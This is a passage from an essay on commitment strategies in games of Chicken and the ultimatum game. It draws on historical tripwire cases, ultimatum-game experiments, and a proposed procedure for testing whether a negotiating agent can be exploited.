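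Respondents in these surveys read about imaginary attacks without hearing a president call for war. Rachel Stein, whose work on revenge Reiter and Poast cite, found that a vengeful public does not push a reluctant leader into war, but that leaders who want to fight can draw on the public's desire for revenge. So a tripwire may still leave the leader free to choose whether to fight.

A modest effect could still deter an attacker. With the payoffs in Chicken, A loses by committing if B refuses more than about 2.9% of the time. If a garrison raised the chance of a response from 1% to 5%, most people would barely change their view of the war, but the attack would no longer be worthwhile. Surveys that find a small effect on average opinion are therefore evidence against the claim that tripwires strongly commit governments to respond, but much weaker evidence against the claim that they deter attackers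 with a great deal to lose.

Reiter and Poast also argue that an attacker who wins quickly can make refusal worse for the defender. If the attacker captures an island or a mountain range before help arrives, it can fortify that ground, and the defender then faces a longer war than it had planned for. The defender may really have been willing to fight the shorter war.

Korea is their best case. In March 1949 Kim Il Sung, the leader of North Korea, asked Joseph Stalin to support an invasion of the South. Stalin first asked how many American troops were there. Kim said there were up to 20,000 and put the South Korean army at 60,000, and Stalin declined. By that September, North Korea estimated that only 500 to 2,400 Americans remained. Stalin approved the invasion in April 1950, after Kim assured him that it would be over within days. Stalin told Kim that the Americans "should not have time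 to come to their senses".

The United States did intervene after the invasion in June, and the war lasted three years. This is discouraging for an agent like B because the defender's refusal to give way did not deter the attacker, who expected to finish before the refusal took effect.

The comparison between 1949 and 1950 is confounded because, in between, the Chinese Communists won their civil war and the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb. Stalin also saw political advantages in a war, including a better hold over the communist world. Another view is that Stalin thought the Americans had lost interest after a January 1950 speech by Secretary of State Dean Acheson that seemed to leave South Korea outside the area they would defend. Reiter and Poast reply that Soviet and Chinese officials privately dismissed the speech as a smokescreen, and that Stalin kept worrying about American intervention.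 They do not claim that the troop withdrawals were enough to cause the invasion.

They also argue that a large British force in Belgium would have deterred Germany in 1914. The German plan depended on crossing Belgium quickly, and Alfred von Schlieffen, who devised it, wrote in 1912 that this would be very difficult if the English army was already there. His remark is useful evidence of what worried German planners. But Britain stationed no troops in Belgium, so we can't compare the observed effects of a large force and a small one.

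As for West Berlin, Reiter and Poast conclude that there was no attack to deter. They cite archives opened since Schelling wrote. Neither Stalin nor his successor Nikita Khrushchev appears to have planned an invasion of the city, and internal discussions do not mention one even as a contingency. But the archives might look much the same if the garrison had worked perfectly, because people seldom discuss options that everyone already considers hopeless.

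American leaders were less committed than the theory implies. During the Berlin crises of 1958–59 and 1961, they recognized that the deaths of American soldiers might draw them into a war they did not want, and they took steps to make such deaths less likely. Once B has bound itself, it has the same temptation to weaken its commitment when the danger begins to look real.

Statistical evidence supports stationing forces on the territory they are meant to defend, but it doesn't settle how large those forces must be. In *Being There*, Gartzke and Kagotani (2017) studied American allies since the Second World War. Deterrence failed less often when a larger proportion of American military capability was on the ally's own territory, and more often when a larger proportion was nearby but outside it. They suggest that nearby forces make it easier for the United States to intervene but leave others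 unsure whether it will. However, part of the difference may arise because the United States placed troops in the countries it already cared most about defending.

In a war game RAND ran in 2016, Russian troops reached the outskirts of the Estonian and Latvian capitals in about 60 hours. But forces already on the spot can also attract an attack. Clingendael's *Visibility, Vulnerability, and First-Mover Incentives* (2026) argues that modern surveillance makes NATO's forward forces in the Baltic easier to find and so more tempting to strike first. It recommends combining a credible presence with dispersed forces that are harder to detect. An agent faces a similar problem if its defense has to be visible to deter, because an opponent that can see the defense can also look for a way to disable it.

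Part of the disagreement comes from conflating making refusal believable with making the prize harder to take. A tripwire is meant only to do the first, while Reiter and Poast's larger forces do both, because they can also stop the attacker or slow it until help arrives. Reiter and Poast concede that slowing an attack may not deter an opponent willing to wait, citing North Vietnam, which fought on for years against a large American army.

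### How people respond to low offers

The ultimatum game is easier to study than war, because experimenters set the payoffs and can repeat the game with as many people as they can afford. The table gives acceptance rates from one set of experiments with $10 to divide, next to the limits from the concession formula. The last two columns are calculated from the acceptance rates.

| Offer | People who accept | Formula's limit | Proposer averages | Responder averages |
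|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 96% | No limit | $4.80 | $4.80 |
| $4 | 79% | 83% | $4.74 | $3.16 |
| $3 | 45% | 71% | $3.15 | $1.35 |
| $2 | 27% | 63% | $2.16 | $0.54 |
| $1 | 20% | 56% | $1.80 | $0.20 |

As a group, these responders are not exploitable. A proposer earns the most on average by offering half, and earns less the greedier the offer. But the margin is tiny at $4. Since 4% of people refuse even an equal split, a proposer who offers one averages only $4.80, which lowers the limit on the acceptance rate for a $4 offer to 80%. The actual rate is 79%, and a slightly different sample could easily have put it above the limit.

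Below $4, people refuse far more often than the formula requires. A responder could accept $2 offers more than twice as often as people do and still leave the proposer no gain from making them. The extra refusals cost responders money, but they give better protection when some other responders are pushovers. Suppose pushovers accept $3 offers 90% of the time and everyone else accepts them 70% of the time, just within the limit. If more than 1 in 14 responders are pushovers, a proposer who cannot tell the two groups apart gains by offering everyone $3. If everyone else instead accepts 45% of the time, the actual rate, pushovers would have to make up about 59% of responders. People may have learned to refuse this often because they live among others who do not, though the acceptance rates alone do not prove it.

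More reflective people protect themselves less well. The Cognitive Reflection Test is a short quiz in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. People who score highly on it accept about 92% of $4 offers and 99% of equal ones. A proposer facing them averages about $5.52 by offering $4 but only $4.95 by offering $5, so a $4 offer exploits them by the definition used here. They still refuse enough lower offers to make those unprofitable.

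Proposers seem to expect low offers to be refused, since about 85% of them offer at least $4, though some may prefer to be fair. When experimenters take away the responder's right to refuse, proposers give less, but many still give something, so both motives play a part.

The most relevant result for telling a boulder from a driver comes from a version of the ultimatum game in which the experimenter forbids the proposer to offer more than $2. Responders are then far more likely to accept $2, although someone who cared only about the final division would respond the same way with or without the limit. People apparently consider whether the proposer could have offered more. This is close to asking whether the opponent would have made the same move if it had expected a refusal, and people seem to do it without any training in decision theory.

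The averages are less informative about individuals. An acceptance rate of 79% could mean that everyone accepts $4 about four times in five, or that four people in five always accept it and the fifth never does. The difference doesn't matter to a proposer that meets a random stranger. But if the proposer can learn which responders always accept, it will make low offers only to them, which makes the second population much easier to exploit. So an agent that opponents can recognize has to meet the limit by itself and can't rely on other responders to reject low offers.

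The difference in stakes also limits how far the results carry over to Chicken. People who give up $2 to punish a stranger may well swerve every time when a crash could kill someone.

### Commitment in the laboratory

Huck and Müller found that experienced leaders mostly kept the first-mover advantage despite Bagwell's theorem, which is reassuring for anyone relying on slightly noisy signals. But those leaders were signaling a single action, whereas B has to convey a policy for a situation that may never arise. Followers have fewer chances to learn whether such a policy is real.

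Commitments rarely clashed in Chlaß and Miettinen's experiment, where half of 12 euros was an obvious midpoint. A designer should not expect clashes to be as rare where no midpoint is as obvious.

### Testing an agent

Evidence from states and laboratories can suggest a range of policies, but a designer still has to find out whether a particular agent is exploitable. Following the definition of exploitation, the designer can have an opponent play the agent many times with a commitment and many times without one, then compare what each side gets in the two cases.

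1. Measure the baseline. Let the opponent keep its wheel, and record what both sides actually get. If the agent is supposed to offer a coin toss but sometimes forgets, the baseline is lower than the designer thinks.
2. Vary the opponent's responsiveness. Include opponents that know the agent's policy and make the best reply to it, opponents that always commit, and opponents that act on what most drivers are like.
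3. Vary the payoffs without telling the agent. Opponents may value winning more than it expects, or fear a crash less.
4. Vary the visibility. Give some opponents an accurate description of the policy, some a description that is occasionally wrong, and some no description. Vary how clearly the agent can see the wheel as well.
5. Let one opponent search for the most profitable commitment it can find, including requests that do not look like commitments.

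The next table shows how three policies perform when some of these conditions change. Each figure is the opponent's average payoff from committing minus its average payoff from not committing, so a positive number means the agent is exploited. Unless otherwise noted, the drivers have the usual payoffs and toss the coin if nobody commits.

| Condition | B gives way 97% of the time | B gives way 90% of the time | B gives way half the time |
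|---|---|---|---|
| Usual payoffs | −0.15 | −7.5 | −49.5 |
| A values winning at 10 | +2.2 | −5.5 | −49.5 |
| A loses only 10 in a crash | +2.55 | +1.5 | −4.5 |
| The drivers have no coin and randomize | +1.9 | −5.45 | −47.45 |
| One driver in five always swerves, and A can't tell which | +0.48 | −5.4 | −39 |

Giving way 97% of the time passes only when all the designer's assumptions hold. Giving way 90% of the time passes under every change except a much less harmful crash. Giving way half the time passes in every case, but B loses far more than under the other two policies each time an opponent commits anyway. A designer who expects few unresponsive opponents can accept that loss in exchange for the wider margin.

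A narrow margin is also hard to verify. At 97%, the opponent gets 5 in most meetings and −100 in a few, so its average varies widely between tests. A tester would need about 128,000 meetings to confirm that committing loses the opponent 0.15, with a standard error a third of that size. At 90%, about 160 meetings would be enough. If the agent is a program, the tester can avoid most of this work by recording the probability it uses before each draw. That is impossible with a government and nearly impossible with a person.

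The test also needs cases in which the agent should give way, because an agent that always refuses would pass the test for exploitation. The agent should steer around falling rocks, keep paying a lender who would repossess the house after a default even if the threat influenced no one, and walk to the station to meet a friend whose phone is about to die.

The designer can use the results to see how much the agent would lose against each kind of opponent, but still has to estimate how common each kind is. That estimate should be based on the place where the agent will be used, and it will go out of date. Opponents may stop committing once they find that it no longer benefits them, and a larger share of those who still commit will then be people who were never paying attention. If the agent meets fewer committed drivers each year but crashes into the same number of them, its policy may therefore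 be working as intended.
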